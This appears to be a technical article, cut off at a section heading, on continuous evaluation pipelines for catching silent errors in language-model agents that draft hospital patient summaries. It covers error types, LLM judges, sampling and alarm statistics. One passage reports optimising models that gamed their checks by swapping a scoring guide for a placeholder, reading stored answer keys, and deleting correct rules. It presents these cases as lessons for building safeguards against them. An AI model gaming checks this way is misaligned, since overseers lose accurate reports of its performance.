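# Automated evaluation loops for catching silent failures of language-model agents in high-stakes work

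## What a silent failure is and why it goes unnoticed

A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that raises no error, no alert and no visible sign of doubt. A loud failure produces an error message, a crash or a timeout, which somebody usually investigates. Silent failures are a particular problem for agents, which here means language models that carry out a task in several steps, calling tools such as a record search and acting on the results. An agent's output is mostly prose, and a wrong date doesn't make prose read much differently. Hospitals increasingly use language models to draft summaries of patient records, and a doctor may act on a summary within minutes of reading it. Automated evaluation loops, which continuously check an agent's outputs while people are using it, are one way to try to catch such failures before they do harm.

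An invented case shows the problem. An agent drafts this summary for a doctor who is about to discharge a patient:

> 74-year-old woman, admitted 3 March with pneumonia, improving on oral antibiotics. Atrial fibrillation, on apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Bronchoscopy on 5 March for a shadow in the right upper lobe, no complications. Kidney function normal (creatinine 78 µmol/L). Fit for discharge tomorrow, GP review in two weeks.

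The summary reads well but contains three faults. It lists apixaban, a drug that slows blood clotting, as a current medication, although the ward team stopped it on 6 March because the patient was bleeding. It omits the biopsy taken during the bronchoscopy, for which the laboratory has not yet reported a result. It also gives a value for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, from an admission the previous October, when this week's value is 164. A doctor who relies on the summary may send the patient home on a drug that makes her bleed, and nobody will follow up the biopsy.

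Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types of fault in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the source. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the source supports, when the correct value is also absent from the source. An omission is relevant information that the summary leaves out. By these definitions, the apixaban and the creatinine are inaccuracies and the biopsy is an omission. The invented summary has no hallucination, but it would have one if it added a rheumatology appointment that nobody had arranged, as a GPT-4 summary did in their study. "Unsupported claim" is a convenient name for both hallucinations and inaccuracies.

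The creatinine value is the tricky one to check because the number 78 does appear in the record. A check that only searches the record for that number will pass the summary.

### From the record to the next note

A silent failure can start before the agent writes any of the summary, when it queries the record system. A query that goes wrong often returns something that looks normal. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this on commercial web services, where a status code of 200 means that a request succeeded. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" returned zero results, again with code 200. Keeping "vp" but writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size filter, because the server ignored the filter and still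 reported success.

The way a service published its rules predicted this behaviour. When a machine-readable description fixed the permitted values, a wrong value led to a proper error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in text written for people, 44 of 61 wrong values failed silently. Only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public interface descriptions had a rule that a machine could check. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose access layer they used for the tests. Their results don't give a rate for hospital record systems, but the mechanism carries over easily enough. An empty reply to a search for pathology results can mean that there was no biopsy, that the laboratory is still working on it, or that the agent searched under the wrong label. Agents are also worse at noticing silent failures than explicit errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they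 treated explicit tool errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values in 58.8%.

At the drafting stage, a language model writes as fluently from an outdated drug list as from a current one, so readers can form a good overall impression of a summary that leaves out information. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians graded summaries of 30 synthetic discharge letters. The content passed 78% of the item-by-item checks. Missing information was the most common error and the medication section was the weakest, yet nearly 70% of the overall ratings were "good" or "very good". The overall ratings rose with the quality of the content, so the clinicians were not responding to style alone. But they had the source letter and 33 content questions to work through, while a doctor on a ward round has no such questions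 and no time to work through them.

Ordinary software monitoring doesn't catch this kind of failure, because it records how long each request took and whether it ended in an error code. In the invented case, every search returned promptly with a success code and the model produced text of the usual length, so every indicator on the dashboard is correctly green. If the pathology search had timed out, the patient might have been better off, because the timeout would have appeared in the logs.

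A doctor signing off on an agent's draft has no correct answer to compare it with. In a laboratory test, experts write that answer beforehand, but on the ward the agent is used because nobody has written it yet. The doctor can only establish whether the draft is right by going back to the record, which is the work the agent is supposed to save. Williams and colleagues worry that meticulous auditing could add to clinicians' workload and cancel the benefit of the technology.

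Other people and other agents then reuse the signed note. A slide on the National Academies website illustrates the sequence but gives no data. In it, a physician signs a note in five seconds, a symptom left out of the note is now missing from the legal record, and the next AI summary treats the error as confirmed history. In the invented case, an agent that summarises the record a month later will find apixaban in the signed discharge summary. If a checker (any automated component that decides whether an output is acceptable) compares the new summary with the record, it will find support for the false statement, because the first agent put that statement in the record.

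The usual ways hospitals learn of harm are also weak here. Duke-Margolis (2026), the health policy institute at Duke University, points out that patients and families have typically detected safety events early, but that clinical AI tools are largely invisible to them. If the biopsy shows cancer and the news arrives four months late, the family may well complain about the delay, but they are unlikely to trace it to a sentence a language model left out.

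### Why an omission is harder to see than a false statement

If a patient summary contains a false statement, such as "on apixaban 5 mg twice daily", a reviewer who doubts it can check the drug chart in a minute. When the summary leaves out a biopsy, the reviewer has no statement to check. To find the omission, they have to read the whole record, decide which facts matter for this patient, and check that each one is in the summary.

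The second step is the hard one, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the emergency notes ran to about 800 words and the GPT-4 summaries to about 235. Most of the content had to go, and deciding which details should have stayed takes judgement. The reviewers agreed slightly less often about omissions (91.9%) than about hallucinations (93.6%) or inaccuracies (95.8%). These differences are small but in the expected direction.

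Automated checkers have the same difficulty. Lin (2026), in *OmitEHR*, notes that detecting an omission requires knowing which facts in the record are important, and that existing methods specify this by hand, ignore it, or have a language model work it out afresh each time. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges, which are language models used as checkers, on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for a fault planted in one. A judge succeeds on a pair if it scores the flawed note lower, so guessing gives a success rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the success rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

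### Counting the errors and grading the harm

Somebody has to count and grade the errors to know whether they matter for patients. The best-known scheme for this comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Tortus AI, a company that makes clinical documentation software. The team generated notes from transcripts of mock consultations with general practitioners. They ran 18 experiments of 25 transcripts each, mostly varying the prompt or the workflow, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript for unsupported content, and every sentence of the transcript against the note for omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

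Their "hallucination" is broader than the one defined earlier and takes in contradictions, so it corresponds to an unsupported claim. They divide it into four types:

- fabrication, where the source contains no evidence for the statement (43% of cases)
- negation, where the note denies a clinically relevant fact (30%)
- contextual error, where the note mixes up unrelated topics (17%)
- causality, where the note gives a cause that nobody stated (10%)

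They sort omissions by what is missing: the current problem, the patient's history (including medication and allergies), or the information and plan the doctor gave.

The team first grades an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. It then estimates risk as medical device makers do, by combining the error's likelihood with the severity of its possible consequences. Likelihood ranges from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%). Severity ranges from a minor injury or upset to one patient, through the death of one patient, to the death or permanent incapacity of several.

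| | Unsupported claims | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of these, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows show the counts divided by the 450 notes. Major omissions outnumber major hallucinations (unsupported claims) by more than three to one, which the percentages in the second row don't show because they have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are the more dangerous type because a larger share of them is major. That is true of any single error, but a hospital concerned about the total number of dangerous errors should focus on omissions first.

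Results also varied widely between set-ups, which the pooled rates don't show. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Major unsupported claims rose to 25, from 4 with an earlier structured prompt, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Another series of prompt changes cut major omissions from 61 to none. Both changes produced tidy notes, so nobody could have told the good one from the bad one without the doctors' annotations.

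There are reasons for caution about these figures. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the consultations were mock ones, and the only model tested was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Tortus says on its website that models have improved since and probably make fewer errors. In the paper's own comparison, notes written by clinicians had fewer omissions than the model's but slightly more hallucinations, although the paper presents its best set-ups as better than published figures for human note-taking. The task was also easier in one respect than summarising a hospital record, because a transcript covers one conversation on one day, so an old test result, such as last October's creatinine, is unlikely to end up in the note.

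Asgari and colleagues were unusual in grading harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of this kind, cites a review of 30 papers on medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) have since adapted failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to generated clinical text. FMECA is an engineering method for ranking the ways a process can fail.

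The study by Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both long superseded. The models summarised 100 randomly chosen emergency department visits. Of the GPT-4 summaries, 10% contained an inaccuracy, 42% a hallucination and 47% an omission, while 33% had no errors. For GPT-3.5-turbo the figures were 36%, 64% and 50%, with 10% free of error. Many of the hallucinations were artefacts of the model filling in words that the hospital had blacked out for privacy, or fairly harmless additions of standard advice on when to come back. If these are not counted, 47% of the GPT-4 summaries were free of error.

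One physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7. The mean was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. In one, the model filled in a blacked-out passage by inventing a stroke for a patient with migraine. In another, the summary left out the activation of the hospital's stroke alert, and in the third it left out a measurement of eye pressure.

Hallucination rates can differ widely because some studies count summaries and others count sentences. The San Francisco reviewers' rate of 42% is a share of summaries, while Tortus AI's 1.47% is a share of sentences. Counted per document, the two results are quite close. The San Francisco reviewers listed 58 unsupported claims in 100 GPT-4 summaries, or 0.58 per summary, and Tortus AI found 0.42 per note. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and some of that spread is probably due to what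 the researchers divided by.

### Why word-overlap scores miss these faults

Having doctors read every sentence is slow and expensive, so researchers have long used automatic scores. The most common score for summaries, ROUGE, measures how many words a generated text shares with a reference text written by a person. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual variant, ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and reports what fraction of the text that sequence makes up.

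Suppose the reference contains "apixaban stopped on 6 March after bleeding". A summary containing "apixaban continued on 6 March after bleeding" would put the patient in danger, but it scores about 0.86 on word overlap because six of its seven words match. The correct summary "anticoagulant withheld because of haemorrhage" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. Leaving a short sentence about a biopsy out of a 235-word summary lowers the score by a few points at most, the same as leaving out a sentence of similar length about the hospital food.

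Newer scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning rather than words, so they handle paraphrase better. Croxford and colleagues still find that these scores often miss hallucinations and are poor at distinguishing relevant content from irrelevant. A single score also doesn't show where in the text the error is. More fundamentally, scores that need a reference can't be used live on the ward, where there is no reference.

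### The evaluation loop and the measures of a checker

An evaluation loop is a repeating process of logging outputs, checking them, raising alerts, making repairs and testing those repairs. In the invented case, the system might store the summary with a snapshot (the record exactly as it stood at that moment) and a trace (the agent's sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results). A checker could then compare the drugs in the summary with the stop orders in the snapshot and flag apixaban. An engineer would read the trace, see that the medication search returned the list from the day of admission, and correct the query. Before the change went live, the team would run the new version on a gold-standard set, which consists of stored cases with answers agreed on by experts. They would test it because a sensible-looking change can make the notes much worse, as the fact-extraction experiment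 at Tortus AI showed.

Three measures describe how good the checker is. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Precision is the share of its flags that are real failures.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 summaries, 50 have a serious fault. A checker flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 good ones. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%, but its precision is only about 30% (40 of 135 flags), so a clinician who follows up the flags will find no serious fault in about seven cases out of ten. Precision also depends on how common the faults are. If the agent improves and only 10 summaries in 1,000 are faulty, the same checker raises about 8 true flags and 99 false ones, and its precision falls to about 7%.

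The three measures also differ in how much work they take to estimate. To estimate precision, a team only has to review the outputs that the checker flagged, which it will probably do anyway. To estimate sensitivity, somebody has to search a sample of the outputs that the checker passed for failures it missed. If a team skips this search and the checker never flags a missing biopsy, the team will conclude that no biopsies are missing.

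## How a continuous evaluation pipeline works and what it can detect

A continuous evaluation pipeline is an evaluation loop that runs for as long as an agent is in use. Stanford already monitors its health-record assistant, ChatEHR, this way, but a hospital that wants to build its own pipeline may struggle to find instructions. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI)'s *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for discharge summaries recommends several measurements to make before release, including PDQI-9, a nine-item questionnaire on which doctors rate a note, and DocLens, which counts how many facts from an expert's summary also appear in the generated one. But the framework's part on monitoring after release leaves the method and metric fields blank under all five headings.

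### The steps of the pipeline

The pipeline first stores everything needed to judge an output later: the snapshot of the record, the prompt, the exact model version, the trace and the finished summary. It must do this when the summary is generated, because staff will add to the record within hours and a vendor may update the model without telling the hospital. The trace matters because a faulty answer can look fine on its own. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested LLM judges on pairs of runs by agents working in health records, where one run was correct and the other contained one of eight types of clinical error. The judges needed to see the record system's responses to detect errors that weren't visible in the final answer, while seeing the agent's reasoning helped little.

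Fixed rules then run on every output. A rule is ordinary code, so it costs almost nothing and gives the same answer each time. Three rules would have caught all three faults in the invented summary:

- no drug that the summary lists as current may have a stop order in the snapshot
- every laboratory value must come from the current admission
- every test still awaiting a result must appear in the summary

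Automated checks rarely catch omissions, but the last rule can because the laboratory system keeps a list of pending tests. A rule can detect only problems that somebody thought of in advance, and only from what staff entered in structured fields. If a doctor wrote "holding the blood thinner for now" in a free-text note and nobody entered a stop order, the first rule will pass the summary.

The pipeline sends two samples of the outputs to an LLM judge, which can read free text. A random sample, say 100 summaries a day, shows how often errors occur overall. A risk-weighted sample includes more of the summaries where an error is likely or would do serious harm, such as those of patients who take blood thinners, have very long records or are waiting for a biopsy result. This sample turns up more errors for the same effort. However, its error rate will be higher than the rate across all summaries,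 so the team can't report it as the overall rate without correcting for each summary's chance of selection.

The wording of the judge's question makes a large difference to its accuracy. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation loop at Suki, which sells software for drafting notes from consultations. They derived the judge's questions from a year of clinicians' complaints. One common complaint was that material appeared in the wrong section of the note. When they asked about this in one broad question, the judge found every fault they had planted but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. They then split the question into narrow ones about pairs of sections, such as whether a sentence in the patient's history contains a plan or a definitive diagnosis. This raised Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is guessing and 1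 is perfect) from 0.30 to 0.72. Part of the gain came from more careful prompts. With equal effort on the prompts for both versions, the gain was 0.19 to 0.26, and the broad question was still better for screening whole notes.

Clinicians complain only about faults they notice, so questions derived from complaints leave a gap. If nobody notices a missing biopsy, nobody will complain about it, so a team also has to write questions about the faults it fears.

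LLM judges are also biased towards longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning and the output of related models, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies by Li, Li and colleagues (2026). They suggest hiding which model wrote the text, controlling for length and repeating the judgement.

The judge is cheap to run. Asking Suki's four narrow questions cost $24.71 per 1,000 notes, compared with $5.90 for the single broad one. At that price, a hospital producing 1,000 summaries a day could have the judge read all of them, but it would be limited by how many flags its experts could follow up.

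The experts receive the flagged cases along with some of the cases the judge passed. The pipeline should mix the two groups and hide the judge's verdicts, since a doctor who knows a summary was flagged will probably look harder for a fault. The team needs the passed cases to estimate the judge's sensitivity, so it should keep them in the review even when time is short.

The experts' verdicts go into the gold-standard set, where each confirmed failure becomes a test that later versions of the agent must pass. The set needs checking too. Gupta and colleagues had three clinicians check 40 notes from ACI-bench, a widely used public reference set of consultations paired with expert notes. They found unsupported content in 32 of the notes and missing facts in all 40. One note recorded a tender left wrist for a patient who had come in with pain in the right arm.

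The team reruns the whole set before release once an engineer has fixed the fault, and again whenever the model changes. It should compare the results case by case, since a new version that fixes five old failures and introduces five new ones will have the same total score. The team should also rerun the set when the judge's model changes, because otherwise it can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the summaries or the judge.

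### Shadow runs and planted errors

A gold-standard set consists mainly of failures the team already knows about. To look for new ones, the team can do a shadow run, in which the new version of the agent summarises real patients' records but nobody who might act on the summaries sees them. Doctors continue to use the old version. Both versions work from the same snapshot, so the pipeline can list differences between their summaries, such as a drug that only one mentions, and send them to an expert.

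Even a perfect shadow run gives only a limited guarantee. If experts read 1,000 shadow summaries and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), assuming the experts missed nothing. A shadow run also can't show how doctors will use the summaries.

Planted errors test the checker rather than the agent. The team takes a summary that experts have accepted, makes one change, such as deleting the biopsy or listing a stopped drug as current, and sends both versions through the checker among the ordinary cases. The team can then see whether the checker catches the planted error and how often it wrongly flags the originals. The altered copies must never reach a patient's record.

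Gupta and colleagues planted eleven kinds of defect in the ACI-bench notes, one at a time. Their judges found a median of 95% of the defects, in the right place and under the right label. The defects changed ROUGE, BERTScore and similar scores by at most 0.037.

If a language model plants the errors, its work needs checking. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), clinicians reviewed errors that a model had planted in radiology reports. In one case the "faulty" report was identical to the original, and in another the model had only changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with". A checker that passes such a report is right, but the test would count that as a miss. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a safer procedure, in which programmed checks, a second model and clinicians all examine the planted errors. The second model checks that the error is of the intended type, that it could plausibly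 change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that the sentence is still grammatical.

Even well-made planted errors are easier to find than real ones. When Gupta and colleagues compared the same judges with clinicians' own markings of misplaced content, precision was 24% and sensitivity was 13%. Part of this gap comes from differing definitions, because the clinicians often marked something vaguer than one sentence in the wrong section. Fox and colleagues found a smaller gap for added or altered content. Their judge identified the flawed note in 94% of pairs with constructed errors and 83% of pairs with physician-curated errors. Each constructed pair contained only one planted error, whereas real notes often have several. A planted-error test is therefore good for detecting that a checker has broken, for instance if its score drops from 95% to 60% after an update, but it will usually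 overstate how many real errors the checker catches.

### How many of the flags are real

Suppose a hospital generates 1,000 summaries a day and 2% of them contain a serious error. A checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads them all:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No serious error | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are real, so precision is about 25%. If an expert spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing them takes more than five hours a day, and three quarters of that time goes on summaries with nothing seriously wrong. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would help far more than raising sensitivity. False flags would fall from 49 to about 10, and precision would rise to about 62%.

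The table also shows why few teams will know their checker's sensitivity. The four missed errors are among 935 passed summaries, so an expert has to read about 234 of those, on average, to find one. Finding 20 misses, which is hardly enough for a stable estimate, would require reading nearly 4,700 summaries.

A team can't read the true error rate directly off the flags either. The checker flags 6.5% of summaries when only 2% are faulty. If the sensitivity and specificity are known, however, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The flagged rate has two parts:

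flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for routine use. That paper treats a correct output as the "positive" result, so its "sensitivity" is what this section calls specificity.

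When errors are rare, the correction is sensitive to small mistakes in the checker's specificity. If the true specificity is 94% rather than 95%, the same 65 flags imply a true error rate of 0.7%. If it is 96%, they imply 3.3%. A mistake of one percentage point in the specificity can therefore cut the estimated error rate to about a third or raise it by more than half.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty, which depends on how many cases experts have labelled. Suppose the hospital counts flags over 30,000 summaries and estimates the sensitivity and specificity from 50 faulty and 200 good summaries labelled by experts. The 95% margin on the 2% estimate is then about 4 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from zero to 6%. With 2,000 labelled good summaries, the margin falls to about 1.3 points. When errors are rare, almost all of the uncertainty comes from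 the specificity, so most of the experts' labelling time should go to summaries without faults.

Lee and colleagues show that teams can label cases once and reuse the results if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct and not on which model wrote it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that this condition can fail badly when two LLM judges compared two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one shared set of labels for both models made the error larger. It put Gemma 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

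A hospital that keeps its old estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity after switching models runs the same risk. It could conclude with great confidence that the better model is worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting its sensitivity and specificity, with their uncertainty, alongside any corrected rate. He also tested PPI++, a method that starts from the error rate experts found in a labelled sample of the current model's outputs and uses the judge only to refine it. If the judge is poor, the refinement shrinks towards zero, leaving the experts' figure nearly unchanged. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

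The 80% and 95% in this section's examples are made up. The real figures can't be calculated from a formula and have to come from experts reading real summaries, both flagged and passed.

### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Random sampling can take weeks to catch a rare but serious fault. Suppose the agent confuses two patients with the same surname in 1 of every 1,000 summaries, and the judge checks a random sample of 100 a day. The chance that a sample of n summaries contains no such case is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 2,995. It takes about 30 days to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one case. If the judge recognises only 80% of these cases, it takes about 38 days to have the same chance of detecting one. By then, a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day will have issued about 38 with another patient's details in them.

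The expert reviewing the flags also has to recognize the one real case after seeing many harmless ones. With a specificity of 95%, the judge will have raised about 190 false flags over the same 38 days.

Sampling the summaries most likely to contain the fault shortens the wait. Suppose the fault occurs only when two patients on the same ward share a surname, and a tenth of all summaries are written in that situation. A sample drawn entirely from those summaries will contain the fault at ten times the rate, which cuts the wait from 38 days to about 4. Having the judge read every summary shortens the wait by the same amount and costs ten times as much to run, but it doesn't require anyone to guess where the fault is.

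To detect when a common error becomes more common, the team tracks the weekly flag rate and sets an alarm at some distance above the usual level. Suppose the judge checks 200 summaries a week and normally flags 5% of them. Chance alone makes the weekly rate vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations above the usual rate has a threshold of about 9.6%, so 20 or more flags in a week would trigger it.

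If a model update raises the flag rate to 8%, the expected number of flags is 16 a week, which is below the alarm threshold of 20. The chance of reaching 20 in any one week is about 18%. On average, the alarm takes between five and six weeks to go off, and there is about a 5% chance that it will not go off within 15 weeks. With the checker from the previous example, a 3-point rise in the flag rate corresponds to a 4-point rise in the true error rate (3 divided by 0.75). A hospital producing 7,000 summaries a week would therefore have 280 more faulty ones each week, or more than 1,500 on average before the alarm goes off.

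The team can set the alarm lower or check more summaries:

| Checks a week | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm in a week at 8% | Average wait | False alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 standard deviations (20 flags) | 18% | 5.6 weeks | about one in 7 years |
| 200 | 2 standard deviations (17 flags) | 43% | 2.3 weeks | about one in 10 months |
| 1,000 | 3 standard deviations (71 flags) | 87% | 1.2 weeks | very rare |

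Halving the wait seems worth one false alarm in ten months, so a threshold of three standard deviations is probably too high for a hospital with a small sample. An alarm that adds up the excess over several weeks would also detect a moderate rise sooner.

A change in the judge or the patients can also set off the alarm. If the judge's specificity fell from 95% to 92%, the flag rate would rise by about 3 points. The rate might also rise if the ward started admitting sicker patients with longer records. Rerunning the judge on the same planted errors and their unaltered originals shows whether the judge has changed.

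### When the agent and the judge make the same mistakes

The judge is likely to be least sensitive to the errors the agent actually makes, because the two are usually similar models. The calculations so far don't account for this, since they use one sensitivity for every kind of error. Suppose a note says "DOAC held" (DOACs are the drug class that includes apixaban). If the agent doesn't connect this with the patient's apixaban, a judge built on the same model may well miss the connection too and confirm that the drug is current.

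*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models. The paper also used one model's answers to mark the others. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

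A judge from a different company provides only a partly independent check, because judges tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested current judges from three companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Among ten judges built on smaller open models, the average correlation was 0.21. Those ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, according to the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), where n is the number of judges.

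Suppose the hospital adds a second judge that also has 80% sensitivity. The first judge misses 4 of the 20 serious errors a day. If the two judges err independently, the second catches 3.2 of those 4 on average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it catches only 1.4 on average. Neither of these two studies included questions about patient records, so the correlation on the hospital's own summaries could be higher or lower.

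Checkers that work differently should overlap less in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and the small open ones, although the small ones were right only about two thirds of the time. But a different design doesn't guarantee less overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, another kind of automated grader, and found that both went wrong in the same places, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. A fixed rule that looks up stop orders doesn't use a language model, so it can't misread "DOAC held" in the same way. This is a good reason to keep the rules even when the judge seems to make them redundant.

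Planted errors are a poor test for mistakes that the agent and the automated evaluator share, because people choose them without considering what the agent tends to get wrong. Expert review of summaries that the evaluator passed is the part of the pipeline most likely to find these shared mistakes.

### When prompts are tuned to please the judge

Engineers repair the agent in response to what the judge flags, so after enough rounds the flag rate can fall because the summaries are better or because they fit the judge's criteria without being better. Suppose the judge flags statements that have no dated source, and an engineer tells the agent to leave out anything it can't date. The judge will flag far fewer statements, but the summaries will also lose true and important facts, and Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges are hardly better than chance at detecting omissions.

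The problem gets worse when software does the tuning. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites prompts and keeps the version that scores best. One system was meant to bring a judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to those of human engineers. The optimising model replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and the test software silently filled in a 3 for everything. Because most of the engineers' ratings were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system adopted the placeholder as its best version, so the evaluation loop had itself failed silently.

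Other agents in Wahi's systems scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their real success rate was 68%. In another case, data-loading code had corrupted a label in the reference set, and the optimising model deleted correct compliance rules to match it. A mistake in a hospital's reference set could likewise lead an optimising model to delete a correct instruction about stopped drugs.

Wahi's main remedy is to ensure that a judge's approval can never override a rejection by a fixed check. He also keeps a held-out set of cases that the optimising model never sees, and raises a warning when scores improve on the visible cases but not on the held-out ones. Finally, he plants "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them is his own account of contract review, compliance and code, with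 test sets of 9 to 100 cases and no comparison group.

Even without automation, a team can overestimate its agent's performance by using one test set too often, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls adaptive overfitting. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a prompt on the same 100 cases, and each version has a true pass rate of 90%. If their scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 95 or 96% by luck alone. The team will release that version, but the wards will see no improvement. The steady supply of new expert verdicts helps because the team can reserve some of them for a final test and replace them regularly.

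### Monitoring by shared capability

A large hospital may use the same model for dozens of tasks, and each task on its own may produce too few checks for a useful alarm. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that hospitals organise monitoring by capability, such as summarising, extracting information or translating, and not by task. Hospital-course summaries, notes drafted from consultations and discharge instructions all rely on summarising, so the hospital would pool their results.

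The first reason is that general language models tend to fail for different reasons than the machine-learning models hospitals have traditionally used. Those models were trained for one task, such as predicting sepsis, on one population. They get worse as patients come to differ from the training data, so it makes sense to watch each one for that decline. A general language model never had training data for the hospital's particular task, so its failures are more likely to come from prompts, outdated knowledge or the way staff use it. The second reason is that nobody can monitor every task separately as the number of tasks grows, and a weakness that several tasks share may be too small to detect in any one of them.

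Kellogg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital. All three of its summarising tasks occasionally leave information out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It adds a step that shortens the input, and the omissions stop in all three tasks.

Pooling checks across tasks makes an alarm better at detecting shared faults but worse at detecting a fault in a single task. Suppose each of the hospital's three tasks has 200 checks a week and a usual flag rate of 5%. If all three rates rise to 8%, an alarm on the pooled 600 checks has about a 58% chance of going off in the first week, compared with 18% for an alarm on a single task. If only one task's rate rises to 8%, the pooled rate rises to just 6%, and the pooled alarm has about a 4% chance of going off each week.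 It would then take nearly six months on average to go off, compared with five or six weeks for an alarm on that task alone. A hospital would therefore want both kinds of alarm, although using both would produce a few more false alarms.

Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete list of capabilities yet, that one fix may not suit every task, and that very risky uses will still need their own monitoring. They expect LLM judges to screen outputs often and cheaply while people review the flagged cases, and say people must also recalibrate the judges from time to time. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial, so nobody yet knows whether real faults are shared between tasks often enough for pooling to find them sooner.

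## Time frames on the data an agent and its checker may use

Every check in an evaluation pipeline compares a summary with the record, and the record changes by the hour. Two of the three faults in the invented summary come from these changes. Apixaban was a current drug until 6 March, and 78 was a correct creatinine value last October. A time frame is the stated period from which an agent may use data. It lets a program look for such faults, but only if the agent and the checker use the same frame and the system keeps the right dates.

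### Three times and one rule

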